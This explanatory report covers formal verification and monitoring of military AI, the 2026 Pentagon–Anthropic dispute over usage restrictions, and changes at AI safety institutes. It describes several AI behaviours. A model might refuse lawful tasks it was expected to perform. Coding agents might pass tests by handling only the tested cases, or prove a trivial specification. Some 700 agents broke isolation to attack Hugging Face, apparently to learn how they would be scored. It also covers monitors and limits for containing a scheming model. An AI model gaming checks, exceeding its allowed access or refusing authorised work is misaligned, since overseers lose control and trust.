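One critic, commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an online defence of the approach, called it "risible" to claim that useful models of this cautious kind are feasible. The comments also include a request for a specification that would stop an AI system from exploiting human psychology, and nobody has a convincing one. This gap is serious for military AI because an officer who trusts a persuasive but mistaken recommendation may do more damage than a program that exceeds its permissions.

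### Proving the code around the network

The networks are also far too large for current verification tools, which Hatfield-Dodds says cannot usefully handle even a small model with a few billion parameters. The tools must also account for rounding errors in computer arithmetic, because a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for the program that actually runs.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020), a survey, claims that even if someone built a safe AGI, proving it safe would be impossible. It quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted anyone could prove that an AGI would keep its original goal, except for an imaginary design that would need an infeasible amount of computing. These claims are expert intuitions and have not been proved. Omohundro points out that engineers do not have to verify every possible program, because they can choose to build ones they know how to verify.

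Tegmark and Omohundro agree that language models look "far too messy" for easy verification. They expect most of the programs that people finally deploy to be ordinary code, which neural networks helped to discover. Tegmark has described a small success in which an automated method examined a network that had learned to add, wrote a Python program that did the same, and proved that the program adds all numbers correctly. But addition has an exact definition, and there may be no short program for recognising a vehicle under snow. Hatfield-Dodds expects ordinary code to do worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, which would leave some networks in use and their risks unsolved.

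A more practical approach is to verify what surrounds the network instead of the network itself. The guard on the drone works this way, and so did the kernel in HACMS. Ammann describes a similar arrangement for industrial systems. A main controller, which may be a neural network, operates the system while a monitor checks the results, and a simple backup controller takes over if the system approaches a dangerous state. Engineers then try to prove that the combination stays safe whatever the main controller does.

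Engineers can sometimes prove that a system is safe because a proof may be much easier to check than to find. For some systems, they look for a function that behaves like height on a hillside. If they can show that it always decreases as the system moves, the system must settle at the bottom instead of running out of control. Finding such a function for an electricity grid by hand may be hopeless, but a neural network can learn a candidate and a small, trusted program can check it.

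For a headquarters model, engineers could verify the software that limits which files the model can open, which networks it can reach and which commands need an officer's approval. In 2017 JASON advised treating a neural network as a supervised component, and verification would give that advice a firmer basis than testing alone. It would also contain some of the harm from a scheming model, since the limits hold whatever the model intends. But the limits must leave the model able to do useful work, such as advising officers, and the proof would not rule out bad advice.

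### What AI-written proofs change

Until recently, cost was the most obvious reason not to verify more software. Engineers usually have to write a program and its proof together, because working out what an existing program should do is harder than building a new one to a clear specification. This is a problem for armed forces, which own a lot of existing software. Omohundro himself expects a difficult transition in which older systems remain open to attack and people may die as a result.

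AI is already reducing the work needed to prove theorems. Machine-learning systems could prove 56.5% of the theorems in one large library in 2020 and 82.6% in 2022, according to Tegmark and Omohundro. In the discussion of Dickson's essay, Omohundro cited forecasts that AI would prove theorems as well as a person with a doctorate by 2026. Ammann's plan cites a 2025 paper in *Nature* on AI that does formal mathematics at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The plan also reports that Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line biology toolkit on its own, which would have taken a human engineer two to 17 weeks. This was programming rather than proof, but the toolkit has more code than the seL4 kernel.

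If AI agents cut the labour of proof a hundredfold, the proof of seL4 would take one person about six weeks, and proving a million lines of similar code would take 11 person-years instead of 1,100. It would be practical for a defence ministry to verify the software that isolates a model, authorises a weapon or protects a power station. Dalrymple's first idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for connections between critical systems that now run over the internet.

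The buyer would not have to trust the AI that wrote the proof. A small checking program accepts a proof only if every step is valid, and people can examine that program closely. Dalrymple argues that requiring a proof also makes cheating harder. An AI coding agent can pass tests by writing code that handles only the tested cases, but a proof has to cover every case.

The agent can still prove the wrong thing. Suppose the engineers behind the patrol drone ask for a proof that it stays on the road whenever its satellite reading is valid. An agent could satisfy them with a program that marks every reading as invalid. The proof would be correct, but the drone could go anywhere. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. She has funded tools to help them look for exceptions and hidden assumptions, but a few reviewers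 could easily miss such a flaw in the output of thousands of agents.

Making proofs easier to produce helps much less when nobody can define the harm or model the world. AI could write a detailed model of a city's traffic in an afternoon, but experts would still have to compare it with the actual traffic. Easier proofs also don't make a large network's parameters intelligible, although they may help researchers who try to extract simpler programs from networks.

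Such proofs would suit Hegseth's 30-day target for new models well. The proof about the drone's guard holds for any autopilot, so engineers could install a new autopilot every month without redoing the proof. Each new version of the network that identifies launchers among the vehicles on the road would still need its own trials.

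## Who sets the limits on military use, the supplier or the state?

Engineers can sometimes prove that software keeps a model within set limits, but someone has to choose those limits. Armed forces usually set their own. A company that sells rifles, for example, has no say in where soldiers fire them. AI companies have more influence because they sell their models under terms of use and train them to refuse some requests.

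In 2026 this led to a public break between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled largely for Anthropic. The government did not dispute most of the facts she relied on but drew very different conclusions from them.

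### The contract and its two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

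Military users had looser terms than the public. They could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, conduct offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence. But the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which most press reports call fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic could enforce these two restrictions only through the contract. Once it had delivered a model, it could not read the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. If an officer broke the terms, the company could have learned of it only from someone else.

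In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In his January strategy, Hegseth then required "any lawful use" language in the department's AI contracts.

The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Neither side had a particular operation in mind, so the dispute was mostly about who could rule these uses out.

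From December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei wrote that the restrictions reflected what Anthropic knew about how its models fail, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a security risk and as an essential supplier.

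Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said he could not "in good conscience" give it the access it wanted. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out.

About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Read literally, the ban meant a firm selling boots to the army could not use Claude to answer customers' emails.

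Michael wrote the supporting analysis afterwards, on March 2, in a four-page memorandum. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also wrote that the company had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain", become hostile in the press, and questioned the use of its technology during active operations. Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei a revised contract and told him, "I think we are very close here."

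Two of Michael's complaints are weaker than they sound. He later explained that the "approval role" referred to a December meeting where Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either restriction. The questioning was a comment an Anthropic executive made to a software supplier. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

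### Two statutes, two courts

Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. One statute, section 3252 of the military code, dates from 2010 and lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems. Anthropic challenged the designation under that section before Lin in California, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with the company. It challenged the designation under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

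| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 26 | California | Temporarily blocked the designation under section 3252 and both bans | Anthropic was likely to win |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act | Harm to one company's finances counted for less than interference in wartime procurement |
| August 27 | California | Ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims | Retaliation for speech, no chance to respond, and no statutory basis |
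| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the designation under the 2018 act, 2–1 | The Pentagon had enough evidence, and the act does not require a bad motive |

Anthropic won four of its five claims in California, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Judge Lin ruled that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude, but that the First Amendment barred it from punishing Anthropic for criticising its policy. She relied partly on officials' statements, such as Hegseth's complaint of "arrogance" and Michael's claim that the risk had grown as Anthropic took its case to the press. She also ruled that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment by giving the company no chance to respond before shutting it out of federal work.

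Lin also held that Hegseth had exceeded his authority under section 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. A supplier that openly insists on a contract term does not fit that description. The statute also required Hegseth to tell Congress which less drastic measures he had considered, and he had not done so. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic. The company lost only its claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Lin's ruling permanently blocked the designation.

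The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 act. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but said the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions in the California case.

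Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the act does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The two rulings can both be in effect. The Pentagon may bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. Other agencies may use Claude, and contractors may use it in business unrelated to the military.

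Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. Its lawyers argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In the latest known step, on November 18, the government opposed the request, saying that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026), though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

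Both courts ruled on what the government may do to a company that refuses its terms, not on who ought to set the limits. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free" to choose its supplier, and Anthropic never claimed a right to the contract.

### Could Anthropic have disabled Claude?

Michael claimed that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during a battle. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that this was possible. Claude does not change after delivery, and Anthropic cannot update it remotely. To change the model, the company has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before installing it. The government stopped defending the claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly build unwanted behaviour into a future model.

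A company can train a model to refuse certain requests before handing it over, even if it cannot change the model afterwards. Katsas seems to have had this in mind when he wrote that Anthropic encodes restrictions into Claude. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem, but a similar refusal during an attack would be much more serious.

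The Pentagon's own tests should reveal a model that often refuses military tasks, but they might miss a rare or deliberately hidden refusal. The concern about hidden behaviour is therefore technically sound, but it applies to every supplier of large models. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, but it still distrusted the company. If officials are worried about hidden behaviour, they have reason to test all their suppliers' models more thoroughly, and excluding one company does little to address the problem.

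### The replacements, and Washington's interest in Mythos

In May 2026 the Pentagon reached agreements with other companies to use their models on classified networks. Hegseth's January rule called for "any lawful use" terms in such contracts, but the public knows about suppliers' actual limits mostly from the companies themselves.

OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. In July it said its contracts do not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons systems or for "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On their face, the first two limits match those the Pentagon refused to accept from Anthropic, and the third goes further.

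The exact wording could explain the difference. A clause that forbids surveillance "in violation of applicable law" would add nothing to "any lawful use", because the Pentagon would still decide what the law permits. A clause that forbids the surveillance even when it is lawful would give OpenAI what Anthropic had asked for. OpenAI's summary fits either wording. If OpenAI's limits go beyond the law, Hegseth was not objecting in principle to a supplier setting limits when he objected to Anthropic's.

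Replacing Claude took longer than planned. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until September 1, to remove Anthropic's products. Ten days after that deadline, officials still expected to need until October to move the last classified work (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The litigation may have contributed to the delay, but a unit that depends on one company's model cannot replace it quickly.

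Other parts of the government meanwhile sought access to Claude Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws. On April 17, White House officials and Amodei discussed working together on it. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began to deploy it around the same time, according to news reports that Lin cited.

On December 1 Anthropic released a newer version to approved public-sector security teams through Amazon's US government cloud, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Organisations in an earlier trial had reported at least 129,000 confirmed flaws in four months. One of them, Booz Allen, said a single analyst had used Mythos to review eight working systems in 12 days, a job that once took a larger team several months. These are the users' own figures, and Anthropic has not disclosed how many of the flaws were serious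 or how many have been fixed.

Lin took the government's interest in Mythos as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage, which is a fair inference. That interest is weaker evidence about whether they had a narrower worry, that Claude might refuse a lawful order in combat. A government could reasonably trust a model to search its software for flaws and still not want it in a weapon.

### The case for the state

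Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a defence secretary's budget, but the public has no such power over the executives of an AI company. If each supplier could set its own limits, American policy on surveillance or autonomous weapons would depend partly on which company had won the contract. A future supplier might object to a war, an ally or a kind of weapon that most Americans support. Amodei conceded much of this when he wrote that military decisions belong to the Pentagon.

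Armed forces also need to know in advance what their equipment will do. Suppose a ship's crew uses Claude to help defend against a swarm of drones, and the swarm grows too large for an officer to approve each shot. If the contract forbids autonomous fire, the captain must break the contract, call the company for an exception or risk the ship. Anthropic had offered to allow exceptions, but a captain with 20 seconds to decide would not have time to call.

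However, Anthropic had no way to stop the captain. Breaking the contract would probably have led to a legal dispute after the battle, so the claim that the company held a veto was exaggerated. The harm would come earlier, if cautious officers avoided a useful mode of defence or never trained for it because the contract prohibited it.

"Any lawful use" also lets the buyer set more of the limits than the phrase suggests. The law of war applies to every weapon, but the main American rule specifically on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon wrote and can change. Much of what the Pentagon does with AI is secret, so voters may never find out about a use they would have opposed. The democratic argument for leaving the decision to the state is stronger when Congress has set the limit than when an official has.

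### The case for the company

Anthropic's first argument for setting limits is that its engineers trained Claude and have studied its errors. Amodei told Michael that the restrictions came from this experience. Lawyers can establish that an attack would be legal if the weapon worked properly, but not whether a language model will distinguish a missile launcher from a lorry. Suppliers of other equipment already state operating limits, such as a helicopter's maximum load, without seeking authority over the army.

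Anthropic also argued that AI makes surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Suppose an agency lawfully holds phone, travel and purchase records on a million Americans, and an analyst needs two hours to turn one person's records into a profile. Profiling everyone would take a thousand analysts a full year, so the agency would have to choose its targets. If a model could produce a profile in a minute, a thousand copies would finish in about 17 hours. Most people would then lose the protection that analysts' limited time had given them, even though the records and the law had not changed.

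The weakness in this argument is that a supplier knows its model better than it knows the battlefield. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, and the Pentagon ran its own tests with realistic prompts. The helicopter comparison also fits only the restriction on autonomous weapons, and only partly. A buyer can repeat the measurements behind a helicopter's maximum load, whereas Anthropic described its restrictions both as engineering judgments and as essential to its founding purpose.

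A company's refusal may also achieve little in practice. The Pentagon could turn to other suppliers, and Anthropic's restrictions would bind none of them.

### Is the model unreliable, or is the use wrong?

The two sides often failed to address each other's arguments because the restrictions rest on two kinds of claim: that Claude is not reliable enough for a task, and that nobody should do the task, however reliable the model is.

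| | Autonomous weapons | Mass surveillance of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering claim | Claude would make too many lethal mistakes | Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended |
| What would settle it | Error rates in realistic trials, including trials against an enemy who tries to deceive the system | Audits that compare what the user asked for with what the model collected |
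| Ethical claim | A person should decide to take a life | A government should not watch its whole population |
| What would settle it | Moral and political argument, and in the end legislation | The same |

Amodei's argument for restricting use in weapons relied mainly on the engineering claim. Trials could disprove that claim, and better models may make the restriction obsolete. The contract could have prohibited autonomous attacks until Claude had passed agreed tests. The two sides would still have had to agree on an acceptable error rate, which is partly an ethical decision, but they would have known what evidence to collect. Lin's account of the facts includes no error rate for either use.

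Anthropic's restriction on mass surveillance rests mainly on ethics. A model that made no mistakes would make such surveillance more effective, and so more troubling to anyone who objects to it. No test result could therefore give Anthropic a reason to drop the restriction, and its technical knowledge of Claude gives it no special authority on the question. Its better argument is that Congress has not yet considered what AI makes possible.

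### What former officers and officials said

Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic in March, and former national security officials filed another, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google also supported it, in a personal capacity. All the outside briefs filed that month supported Anthropic.

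Seventeen former officials returned to the case in October, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and the former national security advisers Jake Sullivan and Susan Rice. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they describe the Pentagon's process as a "sham" that produced reasons for a decision already made. They say a proper assessment would have identified a specific threat, estimated its consequences and considered alternatives. They also warn that companies will stop building in safeguards if they can be blacklisted for any the Pentagon dislikes, and that the government could lose access to models such as Mythos.

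Leon Panetta, a former director of the CIA, and a group of Catholic theologians also urged a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). A think tank aligned with Trump asked the court to leave the ruling alone, pointing to Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier AI poses (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Given those statements, Anthropic should expect officials to treat its models as a security matter. But the warnings concern frontier models in general, so they give no reason to single out Anthropic.

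The 17 officials have served under both parties, but the best known worked for Barack Obama or Joe Biden, so the argument among former officials partly follows party lines. Their experience is most useful on procedure, since several have made decisions of this kind themselves. It is less useful for deciding whether a supplier should be able to forbid a lawful use, a question their main complaints don't settle.

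None of the briefs filed in March came from a federally funded research centre, which is unsurprising because the Pentagon pays for much of those centres' work. CNAS, an independent centre, has advised agencies with sensitive uses to consider buying from at least two developers. The advice was meant to guard against errors, but following it would also reduce the harm when a supplier refuses a use or an official bans a supplier.

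### Contract, model or statute

The limits could go into the contract, the technology or the law, and the choice largely determines who controls them.

Contract terms are the quickest limits to agree on and the easiest to adapt to a particular model. But they bind only the companies that sign them, and the Pentagon can avoid them by changing supplier. They are also hard to enforce on a classified network, where the supplier cannot see what users do. An independent inspector with a security clearance could check the records without involving the company in operations. Under Memorandum 11, however, suppliers may not disable or degrade critical systems without federal approval, so a company that discovered a breach could do little more than complain or sue.

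**Technical limits** apply whether or not anyone reads the contract. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests or add a filter that blocks them. Claude Gov has some trained safeguards, and a monitor that scores prompts for risk but cannot block them or report the scores to Anthropic. OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Anthropic's Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, written when his company was losing the business OpenAI had just won.

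Neither of Anthropic's two restrictions is easy to enforce by having the model refuse requests. A request to summarise one person's messages does not show whether that person is a foreign spy or one of 400,000 Americans on a list. Similarly, a request to identify which vehicle is probably a launcher may not show whether the answer will go to an officer or directly to a gun. Such limits are better built into the surrounding software, which could count how many Americans' records an agency has processed or block a firing command that lacks an officer's approval. The Pentagon would presumably run this software and could change its settings, so someone outside the department would need to check them.

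The September ruling makes it riskier for a company to train restrictions into its models, because the majority counted such restrictions among the Pentagon's grounds for excluding Anthropic. A developer that wants military business now has a reason to leave them out or negotiate each one in advance.

**A statute** would apply to every supplier and to models that the Pentagon builds itself. It would also reconcile the two sides' demands, since a company could accept "any lawful use" if Congress had made the worst uses unlawful. OpenAI has said it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI and that companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone". But Congress acts slowly, and a detailed rule may soon be out of date.

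Congress has begun to act on autonomous weapons. Basumallik and colleagues examined the House and Senate drafts of the fiscal 2027 defence act in July 2026. The House draft would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on these weapons. The new policy would have to keep commanders responsible for the use of force and include procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends it. The Senate draft has more detailed minimum requirements and keeps the existing standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". But it does not deal directly with waivers, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still exempt an urgently needed weapon.

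Basumallik and colleagues warned that the final text might differ substantially from both drafts. They suggested that a detailed rule could expire after one or two years, so Congress would have to revisit it. An expiry date would suit a restriction based on reliability, because legislators could relax it as the evidence improved.

The drafts included procurement measures to promote competition among AI suppliers and to report AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the department. More competition would make the Pentagon less dependent on any one company, which would weaken the bargaining position of a supplier that wanted to set limits. Basumallik and colleagues also want Congress to ensure that the Pentagon applies its standards to AI developers "uniformly and transparently, not reactively". If the Pentagon had published a list of acceptable restrictions, Anthropic could have known before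 it signed a contract whether its own restrictions qualified.

The AI measures they describe do not cover surveillance of Americans. Without a law on this, the limits would still depend on older privacy law, the Pentagon's own policies and whatever each supplier can negotiate.

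## What happened to civilian AI safety testing

Students, doctors and programmers use much the same frontier models as the Pentagon. The American and British governments first set out to test these models through civilian bodies, but officials have increasingly justified that testing on national security grounds. Some civil rights lawyers fear that the change has pushed aside work on privacy and discrimination. The change could also have helped civilian testers, since security agencies have money, classified information and influence over companies.

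### A defence law for civilian models

The first American reporting rules for frontier models already relied on national security powers. In Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which RAND staff helped to shape, President Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents authority over industry for national defence. The order required companies that trained a very large model to tell the Commerce Department about the training run, how they protected it from intruders, who held the model weights and what red teams had found.

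The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. A computing cluster performing 10^20 operations a second would take about 12 days to reach 10^26.

Much of the order had little to do with security. Biden told agencies to work on discrimination in housing and criminal justice, on privacy, and on the treatment of workers and consumers, but these instructions bound only the agencies. He could compel companies to report because the 1950 act lets the government collect information for national defence, and he had no equally convenient law for demanding reports on bias. The security framing therefore gave civilian officials access to company information that would otherwise have required an act of Congress.

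This access was modest. A company had to report its test results, but it could release a model no matter how badly it scored.

The national security framing included loss of control from the beginning. Biden's definition of the most worrying models covered the ability to help with weapons of mass destruction, help with cyber attacks, or evade human control through deception.

### The 2024 memorandum and the repeal

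Two days after the order, the Commerce Department announced that it would set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST. In his national security memorandum of October 2024, Biden made the institute the companies' main contact for voluntary testing and told it to try to test at least two frontier models before their release. The tests were to cover hacking, biology, chemistry and the ability to act autonomously. He gave classified work to other agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA) was to test for cyber threats, and the Energy Department for nuclear and radiological ones.

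By the end of 2024, the institute and its British counterpart had published reports on their joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The reports covered biology, hacking and software development, but not discrimination.

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day in office. According to the text on CustomsMobile, three days later he told his advisers to review all "policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions" that agencies had taken under it. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports but had not finalized it, so compulsory reporting ended.

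The legally binding part of the system was easier to abolish than voluntary testing. Voluntary testing continued because companies had agreed to it separately and because Biden's 2024 memorandum stayed in force until Trump rescinded it in June 2026.

### Two institutes change their names

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, not on bias or freedom of speech, and they gave it a new criminal misuse team.

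The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a guise for censorship and regulation, but he gave the centre a remit focused mostly on national security, prioritising cyber, biological and chemical risks and the dangers of foreign models. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, in line with Trump's preferred term for AI.

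| | American centre | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Remit before | Testing and standards for safe AI | Misuse, loss of control and effects on society |
| Remit after | National security risks, foreign models and voluntary standards | Serious risks with security implications, including crime |
| Budget | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024; $10 million a year now | £100 million at the start for the taskforce it grew out of; about $80 million a year now |
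| Staff | Small throughout, with recent departures | Grew to more than 100 technical staff, by its own count |
| Published tests before | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, both with Britain | The same two, and an earlier study of five unnamed models |
| Published tests after | Chinese models, including DeepSeek's; publication had stopped by August 2026 | Self-replication, safeguards and persuasion, and a broad report on trends |

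*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a November 2026 Associated Press report, puts the current American budget at about an eighth of the British one. The American centre's funding has not grown in two years, so a security label alone evidently does not attract money.

The names are a poor guide to what the institutes dropped, kept and added:

| Subject | American centre since June 2025 | British institute since February 2025 |
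|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Dropped | Dropped |
| Other effects on the public | Little or nothing published | Kept |
| Loss of control and alignment | Not among the named priorities, but back in guidance of October 2026 | Kept and expanded |
| Hacking, biology and chemistry | Kept, as the main priorities | Kept |
| New subjects | Security and political slant of Chinese models | Crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse |

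Both institutes had already worked on tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats before they changed their names. The renaming removed much of what officials had planned to do alongside those tests.

Most of the bias work that was lost had not yet been done. *Wired* reported in March 2025 that NIST had removed "AI fairness" and "AI safety" from the skills it expected of the institute's outside partners, and had added a request to reduce "ideological bias". One kind of bias test then returned for security reasons. When the American centre evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025, it measured how often they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives. Such a test does not help people whom an American model treats unfairly, such as job applicants.

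The British institute's published work stayed much broader than its new name suggests. In April 2025 it released tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself without permission. That summer it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research. Its researchers also ran experiments on political persuasion with nearly 77,000 people. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that a third of people surveyed in Britain had used AI for emotional support. A foreign enemy might exploit such dependence, but the researchers had good reason to study it even without that risk.

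The two countries adopted similar labels within four months but got different results, so the security framing cannot be the whole explanation. Britain kept paying for a large research staff. The Trump administration distrusted AI regulation in general, and the American centre also lost its leaders. The Associated Press reports that the centre hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days, and that his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST now runs the centre as well.

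### What secrecy makes possible, and what it costs

Anyone who tests whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon has to know the right answers, and American law treats many of those answers as secret from the moment someone writes them down. A company's own testers can ask about published physics, but unlike some staff at government laboratories, they may be unable to tell whether an unfamiliar answer is a dangerous insight or nonsense.

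In August 2025 Anthropic described a filter it had built with such help. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, had been testing Claude in a secure setting since 2024. It then gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate weapons questions from ordinary ones about power stations or medicine. Anthropic based the filter on this list, which no civilian institute could have supplied. On about 300 artificial prompts, the filter caught nearly 95% of the weapons questions and flagged none of the harmless ones.

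Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. If half of the prompts were harmless, finding no false alarms in 150 is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of 2%, by the 3/*n* rule that applies to weapons trials. Critics could test an ordinary safety filter with thousands of new prompts, but with this one they cannot know which answers should worry them.

Secrecy also makes it easier to hide a bad result, and it keeps laboratories from learning from each other's mistakes. The government could reduce both problems without revealing anything about weapons. It could publish the number of tests, the pass mark and the overall result, and let outside scientists with security clearances check the rest, as JASON's members have done for the Pentagon for decades.

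### The voluntary cyber tests of June 2026

Hacking replaced biological weapons as Washington's most urgent worry after models such as Claude Mythos proved very good at finding software flaws. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the order as setting up a voluntary regime for scrutinising frontier models before public release. In its summary of the order, the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) said such models can find unknown vulnerabilities and "carry out complex cyber operations with minimal human input".

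Biden's order required companies to report their own results, while this one focuses on government testing and makes it voluntary. The government may learn more by testing a model than by reading a company's results, but it learns nothing if the company declines.

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework for these tests. It did not release the document, the measures testers would use or the date companies would start, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The framework was still unpublished in September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared.

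This is harder to defend than secrecy about nuclear questions. A hacker might benefit from seeing the exact tasks, but not from learning which agency runs the tests, what happens when a model does badly or how many companies have taken part. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Because the framework is unpublished, the public has to rely on that faith.

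Civilian evaluation continues. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July NIST announced a programme that will grade models in selected areas using data reserved for the purpose. Reserving the data stops developers from training on the test. But the programme grades performance, and a model that performs well can still be dangerous.

CAISI has become less open over the same period. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular systems. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Some people close to the subject think the arrangement could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics worry that political appointees could soften its findings to please the industry without outsiders being able to tell.

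### When the intruder was the company's own agent

The security framing leads testers to focus on hostile states that steal or misuse a model and malicious users who ask it for help. But AI companies' own agents caused the most serious incidents of 2026, by entering other organisations' computers during training or testing.

The largest attack, from July 11 to 13, was against Hugging Face, which runs an online library of AI models. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation would score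 them.

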